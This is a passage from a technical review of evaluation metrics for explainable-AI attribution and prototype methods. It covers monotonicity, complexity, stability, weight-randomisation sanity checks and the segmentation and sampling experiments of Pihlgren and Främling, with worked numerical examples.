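The plain gradient also has an advantage in this test, because all six features run from 0 to 1. Suppose we record $x_0$ in hundredths, so that 0.24 becomes 24, and adjust the function to give the same outputs. The slope for $x_0$ drops from 1.37 to 0.0137, since one unit is now a hundredth as large. The expected loss for $x_0$ stays at 0.513, because not knowing $x_0$ makes the output equally hard to predict in any unit.

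The gradient now ranks $x_0$ below the other three active features. The gradient's monotonicity falls from 0.99 to 0.65, and its effective complexity rises from 3 to 4. Input times gradient and integrated gradients keep their scores, because both multiply the slope by a distance in the same units. Input times gradient now has the highest monotonicity, at 0.82.

Converting units is a very small change to a feature extractor. It is reversible, so it leaves both of the extractor's mutual information scores the same, but it changes which explainability method ranks first. For this function, the methods and extractors are not "orthogonal" even in the weaker sense that the methods keep the same order under every extractor. Putting all the features on a common scale avoids this particular reversal, and the Avila measurements were already normalised.

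### Different scores under the same names

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's monotonicity shares its name with an earlier score from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, by Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019). They start with every feature at a base value that the user supplies. They then restore the features with positive attributions one at a time, from least to most important, and check whether the probability of the class rises at each step. The result is true or false, according to AIX360's *Metrics*, the documentation for their software toolkit.

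This score follows a probability along one sequence of inputs, whereas the 2020 version measures the uncertainty left by each missing feature separately. The 2020 version also works for regression with a suitable loss function.

If we treat the Park function's output as a class score and start from zero, the version from Arya and colleagues returns "true" for all three methods. It would return "true" for any ordering of $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, because restoring any of them raises the output while $x_3$ is still at zero. For this function, the test checks only whether the method gets the signs right.

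On photographs, the score can be constant for a different reason. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, found that the probability almost never rose at every step, so the score was practically always "false". They replaced it with the percentage of steps on which the probability rose, which at least lets one method score higher than another. In a demonstration of Quantus, a Python library of explanation metrics, the score was instead "true" for all 20 images.

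Monotonicity has since been defined in other ways. In the BEExAI library, it means that each restored feature should change the prediction at least as much as the one before it. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) uses the term for an inequality between two inputs, one of which is at least as large as the other on every feature.

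The meaning of effective complexity has also changed. The description of Quantus on PyPI, the index of Python packages, defines it as the number of attributions whose size exceeds a threshold. This is nearly the same as the plain complexity count, and one can compute it without running the model. In the Quantus demonstration, which uses a threshold of 0.00001 and images of 50,176 pixels, saliency maps score 50,176 on 19 of the 20 images and 50,175 on the other. The original metric might have given much lower scores, if fixing a small part of each image was enough to preserve the output. Anyone comparing effective complexities from two papers should check which definition each one uses.

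### One news excerpt

The second test of the 2020 attribution scores uses a real classifier, a convolutional network that sorts excerpts from the AG News collection by topic with 89 per cent accuracy. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez explain its output for a single excerpt about an alleged coup plot in Equatorial Guinea.

| | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
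| Complexity | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Monotonicity | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Effective complexity | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| Share of altered texts that kept the class | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Every method gives a non-zero attribution to 25 words, so plain complexity can't distinguish the methods, but effective complexity clearly does. For integrated gradients, six words are enough, including "coup", "equatorial", "guinea" and "breaching". Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez interpret this to mean that the method finds the right group of words but misjudges the importance of each word within it. This is plausible because if "equatorial" and "guinea" provide the same evidence, for example, losing one of them would have little effect, and each would have a low expected loss.

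The last row comes from the perturbation test with random replacement words. For each method, the test kept a number of top words equal to the method's effective complexity and replaced the rest. The class stayed the same about as often with integrated gradients as with the gradient, even though 11 fewer words were kept. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez say this confirms the breadth of the explanation.

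The confirmation is weaker than it sounds, because the test largely repeats the calculation behind effective complexity. That score is the number of words one has to keep for the expected loss to stay under the tolerance when the others vary. If the tolerance is the same for all three methods, we would expect similar results in the perturbation test. The test does show that staying under the tolerance preserved the class about three times in four, which a reader could not infer from the loss alone. Differences of one or two percentage points mean little, because with 100 altered texts per method, chance alone would typically move each share by about four points.

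The monotonicity scores are no more reliable. For 25 words, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.20, so even the best score here, 0.35, is less than two standard deviations from zero.

The methods also rank differently on the Park function and the news excerpt. The gradient was first on monotonicity and joint first on effective complexity for the Park function, but last on both for the news excerpt. Integrated gradients went from last to first on effective complexity. We can't tell whether this reflects a difference between text and simple formulas or just between two inputs.

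Other data suggest that scores vary a lot from one input to the next. The Quantus demonstration computes the 2020 monotonicity for integrated gradients on the same 20 images, perturbing the pixels in 16 large groups. The scores range from −0.66 to 0.92, with an average of 0.23, and seven are negative. Someone who tested only one image could therefore conclude that the method was nearly perfect or that it had the importances backwards, depending on the image. Comparing methods on the same input removes some of this variation, but a single excerpt isn't enough to tell how much.

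The obvious remedy is to score more inputs. *GLEAMS* (2024), which proposes a new explanation method, computes the expected-loss monotonicity at every point of a test set. This takes more computation, since each feature of each input needs its own set of model runs, but it lets us check whether one method's lead is larger than the variation between inputs.

### Scoring a set of examples

The expected-loss scores need an attribution for each feature, so they can't score prototypes. For a set $E$ of $N_E$ examples meant to explain the prediction $y^*$, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez define two other quantities:

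$$\text{non-representativeness} = \frac{1}{N_E}\sum_{x \in E} l\big(y^*, f(x)\big), \qquad \text{diversity} = \sum_{\substack{x_i, x_j \in E \\ x_i \ne x_j}} \frac{d(x_i, x_j)}{2N_E}$$

The first is the average loss when the model runs on the examples, and it mainly measures faithfulness. The second is the sum of the distances $d$ between the examples, and it measures breadth. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) has since adopted both as metrics for explanations that use representative samples.

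The table gives the scores used in the earlier comparison of prototypes for rotated handwritten digits. The published numbers are hard to interpret, so the table also converts them into probabilities and distances. The probabilities are correct only if the loss is cross-entropy, and the distances only if the sum counts each pair in both orders.

| Method | Non-representativeness | As a typical probability | Diversity | As an average distance |
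|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-medoids | 0.04 | 0.96 | 8.81 | 3.52 |
| MMD-critic | 0.30 | 0.74 | 9.59 | 3.84 |
| ProtoDash | 0.70 | 0.50 | 11.01 | 4.40 |

On these assumptions, the network gives the intended digit a probability of about 96 per cent on a typical k-medoids prototype and 50 per cent on a typical ProtoDash one. "Typical" may be misleading for ProtoDash, because a score of 0.70 for one digit could mean that the network gives the intended digit about 50 per cent on all six prototypes, or that it gives almost 100 per cent on five of them and less than 2 per cent on the sixth. The second case would explain how ProtoDash's prototypes can point to a specific confusion, such as 7 with 2. An average loss can't distinguish the two cases, so it would help to report the loss for each prototype as well.

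Diversity depends on the length of the list. If the average distance between two examples is $\bar d$, there are $N_E(N_E - 1)$ ordered pairs, and the formula reduces to

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{N_E - 1}{2}\,\bar d$$

Eight examples with the same average distance as the six from k-medoids would score 12.3, more than ProtoDash's 11.01, although they would be no more varied than the six. The published comparison is fair because every method supplies six prototypes per digit. The average distance $\bar d$ would be a better score for comparing lists of different lengths. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also plot both metrics against the number of examples and recommend ProtoDash for generality and k-medoids for faithfulness when the list is short.

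Non-representativeness depends only on the model's output on the examples, so a set can score low without being representative in the everyday sense. Six almost identical images of a 4 score a perfect 0 if the network classifies them as 4 with certainty, and so do six bizarre images that it classifies the same way. MMD-critic, by contrast, selects examples to match the distribution of the whole dataset.

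Diversity is close to zero for the six near-copies, but it misses subtler repetition. Suppose three of the examples are near-copies of one 4, the other three are near-copies of another, and the two groups are 10 units apart. Nine of the 15 pairs have a distance of 10 and six have a distance of about 0, so the average is about 6. Six distinct examples, each 6 units from all the others, also have a diversity of 6, though a person would learn much more from them. Reporting the smallest distance between any two examples as well would reveal the duplication, since it is close to 0 in the first set and 6 in the second.

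The formula measures distance in the input space, so for digits it compares pixels. The digits in this dataset are rotated, and two 4s in the same handwriting can be far apart if their angles differ. Some of the measured diversity may therefore come from the angles rather than from the shapes the network accepts as a 4. A distance that ignored rotation might rank the three methods differently.

### Whether examples help people predict the model

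Faithfulness and breadth conflict in the digit experiment, and neither score measures which matters more. One way to decide is to test which set of prototypes helps people predict the network's output more accurately. Researchers call this property simulatability, and their experiments provide a procedure for testing it.

*ConSim* (2025), which evaluates concept-based explanations, divides such an experiment into three phases. Participants first read a description of the task, and possibly an explanation of the model as a whole. They then study examples with the model's predictions. Finally, they guess the model's output on new inputs, and the score is the share of correct guesses. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses two phases to test whether people predict a language model's behavior better after seeing the model's explanations of its own answers.

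The results so far mostly concern other kinds of explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes work by Hong and Roth on language models, which found that the reasoning a model writes out before answering was a substantially better guide to its behaviour than feature attributions. This is some evidence against relying on attributions for prediction, but it doesn't show how prototypes would compare. In the *ConSim* procedure, researchers use labelled examples as background when testing something else.

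The same procedure could test the examples. During the second phase, one group would study the k-medoids prototypes, another ProtoDash's, and a third six random digits, all with the network's predictions attached. If the k-medoids group did worse on 4s with a closed top, that would show how much the prototypes' low diversity had hurt its performance. The random group matters because people might learn just as much from random digits as from chosen prototypes.

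Human studies are slow and hard to scale, so researchers have begun to use language models as the participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* finds that these models can bypass the explanation. That would be a serious problem with handwritten digits, because the network is right 92 per cent of the time, and a language model that already reads digits well could guess most of its outputs without any prototypes. The informative cases are the other 8 per cent, where a correct guess requires knowing how this particular network makes mistakes.

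## Scoring simplicity, stability and dependence on the trained model

Some faults in an explanation are detectable without knowing which features really matter. The explanation may refer to more features than a person can take in, change when someone adds a little noise to the input, or look the same whether or not the model has been trained. Three families of scores check for these faults, but some worthless explanations get top scores in each family.

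### Sparseness and entropy

Counting the non-zero attributions is a crude measure of simplicity, because a feature counts fully even if its attribution is tiny. Two finer scores measure how far the importance is concentrated on a few features. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, describe sparseness as the Gini index of the absolute attributions and complexity as the entropy of the attributions after normalisation. Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of income. With attributions $a_1, \ldots, a_d$ and shares $p_i = |a_i| / \sum_j |a_j|$, the two scores are

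$$G = \frac{1}{2d}\sum_{i,j} |p_i - p_j|, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

A simple explanation has a high $G$ and a low $H$. The table gives both for three attributions over four features.

| Attribution | Gini index | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the first row, the large share differs from each of the three small ones by 0.8. The sum counts each of these pairs in both orders, so it is 4.8, and dividing by 8 gives 0.60. Entropy is easier to interpret when converted to a number of equally important features. An entropy of 0.59 corresponds to $e^{0.59}$, or 1.8, such features, and the even attribution corresponds to exactly 4. A plain count of features would be 4 for both.

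The last row has the best possible values for four features, and they would be the same whichever feature had the 1. An explanation that attributes every prediction to the top-left pixel would therefore also get the best possible values. Neither formula involves the model, so neither can penalise such an explanation. Effective complexity, as Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez defined it, partly avoids this problem because it tests whether the top features are enough to preserve the output.

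### Heat maps with one bright region

Klein and colleagues applied both scores, and the version of effective complexity that counts attributions above a threshold, to 17 explanation methods. The three scores agreed almost perfectly, but the researchers found this suspicious because the ranking contradicted what they saw in the pictures. On images, layer-wise relevance propagation, which tends to pick out few pixels, had an average rank of 1.0, the simplest. Grad-CAM averaged 12.0 and its variant Grad-CAM++ averaged 14.0, although their maps looked less noisy and more localised.

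They suggest this happens because all three scores treat each pixel separately and ignore where it is. A small calculation shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a class activation map divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so that each cell covers 1,024 pixels. One explanation spreads all its importance evenly over a single cell. Another spreads it over 98 scattered pixels, two in each cell.

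| Explanation | Entropy over pixels | Entropy over cells |
|---|---|---|
| One bright cell | 6.93 | 0 |
| 98 scattered pixels | 4.58 | 3.89 |

The bright cell is the more complex explanation when the score counts pixels (1,024 against 98), but it is as simple as possible when the score counts cells. A person looking at the map would probably see one highlighted region, so counting cells seems closer to what they have to take in. The class activation map uses cells as its units, so counting pixels makes the explanation look about a thousand times longer than it is. In Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's terms, the difference comes from the feature extractor.

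The Gini index and entropy of a heat map don't depend on where its pixels are, so shuffling them at random changes neither score. Maeß and colleagues report that some researchers use entropy to check that an explanation is free of noise. This check is questionable because a shuffled map is pure noise but has the same entropy as the original.

Klein and colleagues offer their account as a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain the whole ranking. Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, scores single pixels but came last, with an average rank of 17.0. LIME had an average rank of 6.7 and Kernel SHAP 14.3, although both used the same kind of square grid.

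Measuring each method in its own units would not solve the problem, since a method that treated the whole photograph as one feature would always have an entropy of 0. Adding up every method's attributions over a common set of regions before computing entropy would be fairer, but someone would still have to choose the regions, and small ones would favour the pixel methods again. Klein and colleagues recommend developing new metrics or going back to user studies.

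### Stability under small changes

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes two definitions of stability: similar inputs should have similar explanations, and an explanation should change little when unimportant features change a little. Only the second allows a large change in the explanation when the features that changed were important to the model.

The oldest scores follow the first definition. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) credits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola with one of the first formal proposals, in 2018. Let $\phi(x)$ be the attributions for input $x$, and $N(x)$ a set of inputs close to it. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

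$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Maximum sensitivity drops the division and takes the largest change in the explanation within a fixed distance $r$ of the input:

$$S(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert$$

Lower values are better for both scores. A computer can't try every nearby input, so it samples a few, and the result may be too low but never too high. For images, Klein and colleagues took 5 samples for the first score and 10 for the second. A stable estimate of the first score needed far more than 40 gigabytes of graphics memory.

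Both scores measure the explanation function $\phi$ without reference to the model, so they can penalise a correct explanation. For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ depends on $x_1$ at $(1.00, 0.99)$, where its gradient is $(1, 0)$, and on $x_2$ at $(0.99, 1.00)$, where its gradient is $(0, 1)$. The inputs are 0.014 apart and the gradients 1.41 apart, so $L$ is at least 100, even though the gradient is correct at both points. An explanation that always returned $(0.5, 0.5)$ would be wrong at both points but score a perfect 0 on both measures. For a photograph, the equivalent explanation is a uniformly grey heat map.

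*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes three relative scores that take some account of the model. They have the general form

$$\max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\text{relative change in the explanation}}{\text{change in the input, the output or the internal representation}}$$

The relative change in the numerator makes methods with different scales comparable. If a method multiplied all its attributions by 100, $L$ and $S$ would also rise 100-fold, but the relative scores would stay the same. The three versions are relative input stability, relative output stability and relative representation stability. According to *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), the maximum covers only nearby inputs for which the model's prediction stays the same.

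To see why the choice of divisor matters, suppose a small disturbance changes an explanation by 60 per cent. If the model's output score moves by 3, the ratio for relative output stability is 0.2, but if it moves by only 0.01, the ratio is 60. In the first case the output changed a lot, and a faithful explanation ought to change with it. In the second, the explanation changed while the output barely moved, as happened with the gradient in the barbell video. Dividing by the change in the input instead would give both cases the same score if the disturbances were the same size. *Rethinking Stability* shows that a bound on relative input stability depends on how steep the model is.

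The model's behaviour can change while its output stays the same, though. In the example with $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the model switches from one feature to the other, but the output is 1.00 at both points. The change in output is therefore zero, and the ratio has no upper limit unless the program sets a minimum for the divisor. Relative representation stability can detect the switch if the internal values change. For example, a network might compute the maximum as $x_2$ plus a unit that equals $x_1 - x_2$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. This unit drops from 0.01 to 0, a relative change of 100 per cent.

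The representation score requires access to the model's internals and a choice of layer. *From Movements to Metrics* uses the values just before the final probabilities, which *Rethinking Stability* counts as the output. Relative changes can also become very large when the original value is close to zero. Klein and colleagues switched to a different kind of noise for this score because the usual kind could produce infinite values.

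A poor stability score can also come from random sampling, as in LIME, rather than from the quantity the method estimates. Klein and colleagues ran LIME with 10 samples per explanation on a grid of about 200 blocks. That is too few to estimate the coefficients reliably, so more samples might have removed some of the measured instability.

### Randomising the weights

A method can produce sharp, convincing pictures that have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In their parameter randomisation test, they computed heat maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and computed the maps again. If the maps stay the same, they can't show what the network learned.

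They randomised the network in two ways. In the cascading version, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked down, randomising more of the network at each step. In the other version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They compared the maps before and after randomisation using rank correlation, with and without the signs of the attributions, and two measures of image similarity. The largest network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 stages.

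Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. The maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, barely changed even when the whole network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that outlines objects without a trained model. Its outlines closely resembled some of the heat maps, and a person could easily mistake them for the reason behind a prediction.

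For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline stays visible because both methods multiply something like a gradient by the pixel values. On a handwritten digit with a black background, every background pixel is 0, so its attribution is 0 whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit remains visible even when the gradient is random.

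A second test randomised the data instead. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, although the label had nothing to do with the digit's shape.

### Disputes over the test

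Adebayo and colleagues called their tests sanity checks, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing them as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Some researchers treat a pass as stronger evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds that its heat maps change when the weights are random and suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong for both the trained and the random model.

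Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that whether a method fails the sanity check depends on the task. If a photograph contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so a method could give similar maps for both without ignoring the weights. They built tasks with several objects in each image, where one network had to identify a digit and another a shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those for a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore isn't completely independent of the model. But its maps hardly changed on the Inception network, so this finding is of little help to someone debugging that network.

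Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified during backpropagation was sensitive to the weights. This fits the original result, since guided backpropagation does modify them. According to a later review of the dispute, they also found that the same method could perform very differently when the model and task changed.

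The most thorough criticism comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They noticed that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat several gradient methods on a version of pixel flipping that blurs whole regions. (Several of them had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the answer, but their arguments are easy to check.)

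Their first argument is about noise. One of the usual measures of similarity, the structural similarity index, compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. For two maps of independent random noise, the covariance is about zero, so the similarity is close to zero as well. On this test low similarity is good, so a method that ignores the model and returns fresh noise each time gets a near-perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are themselves rather noisy, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

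Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful explanation should not change completely during the cascading test, which randomizes layers starting from the output. The lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay unimportant in the explanation however random the upper layers are.

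Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. Suppose one group of units makes a positive total contribution to a unit in the next layer, and its activations are at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. Binder and colleagues prove that, if the weights are random, the probability that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3 per cent.

Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have connections that skip a layer and copy its input forward. Randomising a single layer of ResNet-34 left its scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the originals. The model had hardly changed, so a faithful heat map shouldn't have changed much either.

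Binder and colleagues accept that changing the model should change the explanation, but they conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has an effect and can't rank the methods that pass. They suggest measuring change only on the parts of the input that the intact layers respond to, or leaving out whatever passes through the skip connections. Either fix would need tailoring to the network, so the test would lose much of its appeal as one that runs on any model. They also think randomising from the bottom up might be more informative, because it removes the strong activations that the top-down order preserves.

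### One arbitrary pixel with three perfect scores

An uninformative explanation can do well on all three families of metrics. One such explanation numbers the pixels, uses a formula to turn the model's weights into one of those numbers, and gives that pixel all the importance for every input. By contrast, always choosing the corner pixel fails the randomisation test because the choice doesn't change with the weights, and fresh noise is neither simple nor stable.

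An explanation can score well on simplicity, stability and dependence on the trained model without showing how the model uses the image. Suppose a formula uses the model's weights, but not the input, to choose one pixel and gives that pixel all the attribution. The resulting map has an entropy of 0 and the highest possible Gini index. The map is the same for every input, so its local Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity are both 0. If someone randomises the weights, the formula almost certainly picks a different pixel, and the correlation between the old and new maps is practically zero.

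Maeß and colleagues propose a score that catches the uniform grey map, by requiring explanations for different classes to differ. They scale the attributions for each class to sum to 1, put them side by side as the columns of a matrix, and compute the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \ldots$, which measure how strongly it stretches a vector in different directions. The score is

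$$\frac{1}{\sigma_1}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}$$

A higher score is better. If every class has the same uniform map, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero, and the score is 1, the lowest possible. But if the formula for choosing a pixel also takes the class into account, and ten classes get ten different pixels, all ten singular values are 1 and the score is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, the highest possible for ten classes. Maeß and colleagues apply the score to real methods that aren't designed to game it, to study settings such as the amount of noise in SmoothGrad.

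Pixel flipping would quickly expose the trick, because hiding one arbitrary pixel rarely changes a prediction. Simplicity and stability are therefore more useful for choosing between explanations that score about equally well on a faithfulness test. If two attributions lower the "wolf" score equally fast, most people would rather read the one that highlights a single patch of snow.

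## Experiments that change one part of the pipeline at a time

Klein and colleagues ranked 17 explanation methods, each as a whole, so their ranking doesn't show which part of a pipeline led to a high rank. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) varied the parts separately for image classifiers in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. They built over 300 pipelines, ran them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and scored them all the same way.

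### RISE, taken apart

The experiments started from RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanations), which hides random parts of an image and gives a part a high attribution if the model's output tends to be high when that part is visible. They then tested alternatives for each step.

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Segmentation | A 7 by 7 grid, or about 49 superpixels from an algorithm called SLIC |
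| Smoothing | Bilinear or Gaussian for the grid, Gaussian for SLIC |
| Sampling | Hide one segment, hide all but one, random, or "entropic" |
| Sample size | 50, 400, or 4,000 (8,000 for one network, ResNet-50) |
| Calculation | CIU, PDA, LIME, SHAP or RISE |

Random sampling hides each segment with a probability of one half. Entropic sampling starts with samples that hide almost none or almost all of the segments and moves towards those that hide about half, much as SHAP software does by default.

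Let $A_s$ be the model's average output over the samples that show segment $s$, $B_s$ the average over the samples that hide it, and $Y$ the output for the untouched image. RISE uses $A_s$ as the attribution, and PDA (Prediction Difference Analysis) uses $Y - B_s$. "LIME" here is a least-squares fit without LIME's closeness weights or its cap on the number of features. SHAP is the same fit with weights that push the coefficients towards Shapley values. CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility) uses the highest and lowest outputs instead of averages. Pihlgren and Främling tested it only on samples that hide one segment or all but one.

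A hidden segment fades towards the average ImageNet colour, most strongly at its centre. Pihlgren and Främling also use this fading to draw the final map. Per-segment attribution gives every pixel in a segment the same score. Per-pixel attribution gives each pixel a weighted average of the segments' scores, with more weight on segments that alter the pixel more when hidden. This smooths the map across segment borders without extra runs of the model.

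The score is Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG), which combines the results from the two orders of hiding pixels (higher is better). The table shows SRG as a percentage, averaged over the three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and all sampling settings.

| Segmentation and smoothing | Attribution per | LIME | SHAP | PDA | RISE | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, bilinear | Segment | 14.9 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
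| Grid, bilinear | Pixel | 16.5 | 16.4 | 16.3 | 17.6 | 14.1 |
| Grid, Gaussian | Segment | 15.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 15.8 | 11.6 |
| Grid, Gaussian | Pixel | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 14.4 |
| SLIC, Gaussian | Segment | 17.4 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| SLIC, Gaussian | Pixel | 18.2 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 18.8 | 16.8 |

All five calculations score the same on the samples that CIU shares with the other four. CIU has the lowest score in every row only because its averages leave out the large random samples that raise the other four averages.

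Among the other four, the choice of calculation changes the score by at most 1.4 points within a row. Replacing the grid with SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points when attribution is per segment, and switching to per-pixel attribution adds 1.4 to 2.1 points on a grid. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the calculation, which papers usually present as the main contribution, has little effect. They also question studies that compare the original implementations of these methods without correcting for differences in the other parts of the pipeline.

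The title of their paper slightly overstates the case for segmentation. Once attribution is per pixel, SLIC adds only 1.0 to 1.6 points, about the same as the spread between calculations. The gains from SLIC and from smoothing overlap, perhaps because both address the problem of grid lines cutting through objects.

The gain from smoothing also calls for caution, because SRG may score maps higher simply for being blurred. Song and colleagues suspect the same of ROAR and ROAD. Pihlgren and Främling do not test for this, but they question whether such scores can compare different kinds of map at all.

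### Sampling, and a near tie that follows from algebra

The second table instead averages over segmentation and smoothing to show the effect of sampling. It omits CIU, which Pihlgren and Främling tested only for the last two rows, where it ties with the other methods.

| Sampling | Samples | LIME | SHAP | PDA | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Random | 400 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
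| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Entropic | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Entropic | 400 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| Entropic | 4,000 or 8,000 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 |
| Hide one | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Hide all but one | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

Sampling matters far more than segmentation. LIME's score runs from 6.8 to 25.8 depending on which samples it gets and how many.

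The calculation also matters a lot in some rows. With 50 random samples, LIME and SHAP score 9.2 points lower than the other two. A likely reason is that the fit has up to 49 coefficients and an intercept, about as many unknowns as samples. It can then match every sample exactly, so anything unusual in a sample directly affects the coefficients. This would also explain why LIME and SHAP have the same score, since weights make no difference to a fit with no errors. LIME normally penalises large coefficients, which might have reduced the problem.

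With thousands of random samples, PDA, LIME and RISE get almost the same SRG, because SRG depends only on the order of the attributions and the three methods rank segments in almost the same order. Let $A_s$ and $B_s$ be the average outputs over the samples that include and exclude segment $s$, and let $Y$ be the output for the full image. RISE ranks segments by $A_s$, and PDA ranks them by $Y - B_s$. If each segment appears in exactly half of the samples, $A_s + B_s$ is twice the overall average output, which is the same for every segment, so the two rankings are identical. If the samples include every possible combination of segments, LIME's least-squares coefficient is $A_s - B_s$, which also gives this ranking. Large random samples come close to these conditions.

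The calculation seems to matter little partly because the methods tested were closely related. The finding doesn't extend to gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, which use the network's internals. Blücher and colleagues found much wider gaps in SRG between methods from different families, though some of these gaps may be due to differences in the units.

### Testing the strong reading of "orthogonal"

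On the strong reading, the effects of the parts simply add up, so the gap between two methods $m_1$ and $m_2$ must be the same whatever else the pipeline contains. For two versions $e_1$ and $e_2$ of another part, this means that

$$\Delta = \big[Q(e_1,m_1) - Q(e_1,m_2)\big] - \big[Q(e_2,m_1) - Q(e_2,m_2)\big]$$

should be zero.

With 400 samples, SHAP is 0.6 points behind PDA under random sampling and 8.3 points ahead under entropic sampling, so $\Delta$ is −8.9. SHAP also moves from last of the four methods to first, so even the milder condition, that the methods keep the same order, fails.

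SHAP's weights may explain this, because they are largest for samples that hide very few segments or nearly all of them, which entropic sampling supplies. Random sampling usually hides about half the segments. With 49 segments, a sample that hides 14 gets over 100 times the weight of one that hides 24, so the fit depends largely on a few unusual samples and makes little use of the rest. PDA has a different problem at 400 entropic samples. About 100 of them hide one segment or all but one, which leaves only about 300 to cover the 2,352 possible samples that hide two or all but two. Some segments are probably in the chosen pair much more often than others, which would make their averages hard to compare.

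This is a clear interaction with sampling, but it is unclear whether sampling belongs to the extractor or to the method. If it belongs to the method, the result only means that "SHAP" does not fully describe a method until someone specifies the samples. Segmentation is a better test because it clearly belongs to the extractor.

The strong reading fits the segmentation results much better. Switching from the grid to SLIC, with Gaussian smoothing and per-segment attribution, raises the scores of PDA, LIME, SHAP and RISE by 2.2, 2.4, 2.9 and 2.2 points. The largest $\Delta$ between any two methods is 0.7, less than a tenth of the largest for sampling. RISE stays first. SHAP moves from fourth to second, but its lead over LIME is only 0.1 points and may be due to chance, since the published tables have no margins of error.

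But averaging over the sampling settings could hide a larger interaction. RISE's lead in the segmentation table depends on a single sampling setting. If we leave out the row with 50 random samples and average the other seven, LIME comes first with 17.9, followed by SHAP with 17.7, RISE with 17.5 and PDA with 16.2. A segmentation table for one fixed sampling setting might look quite different. Pihlgren and Främling have put their complete data online, so readers could check this. The data can't show the effect of changing the number of segments, because both segmentations have a target of 49 segments.

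### Smaller segments hide less

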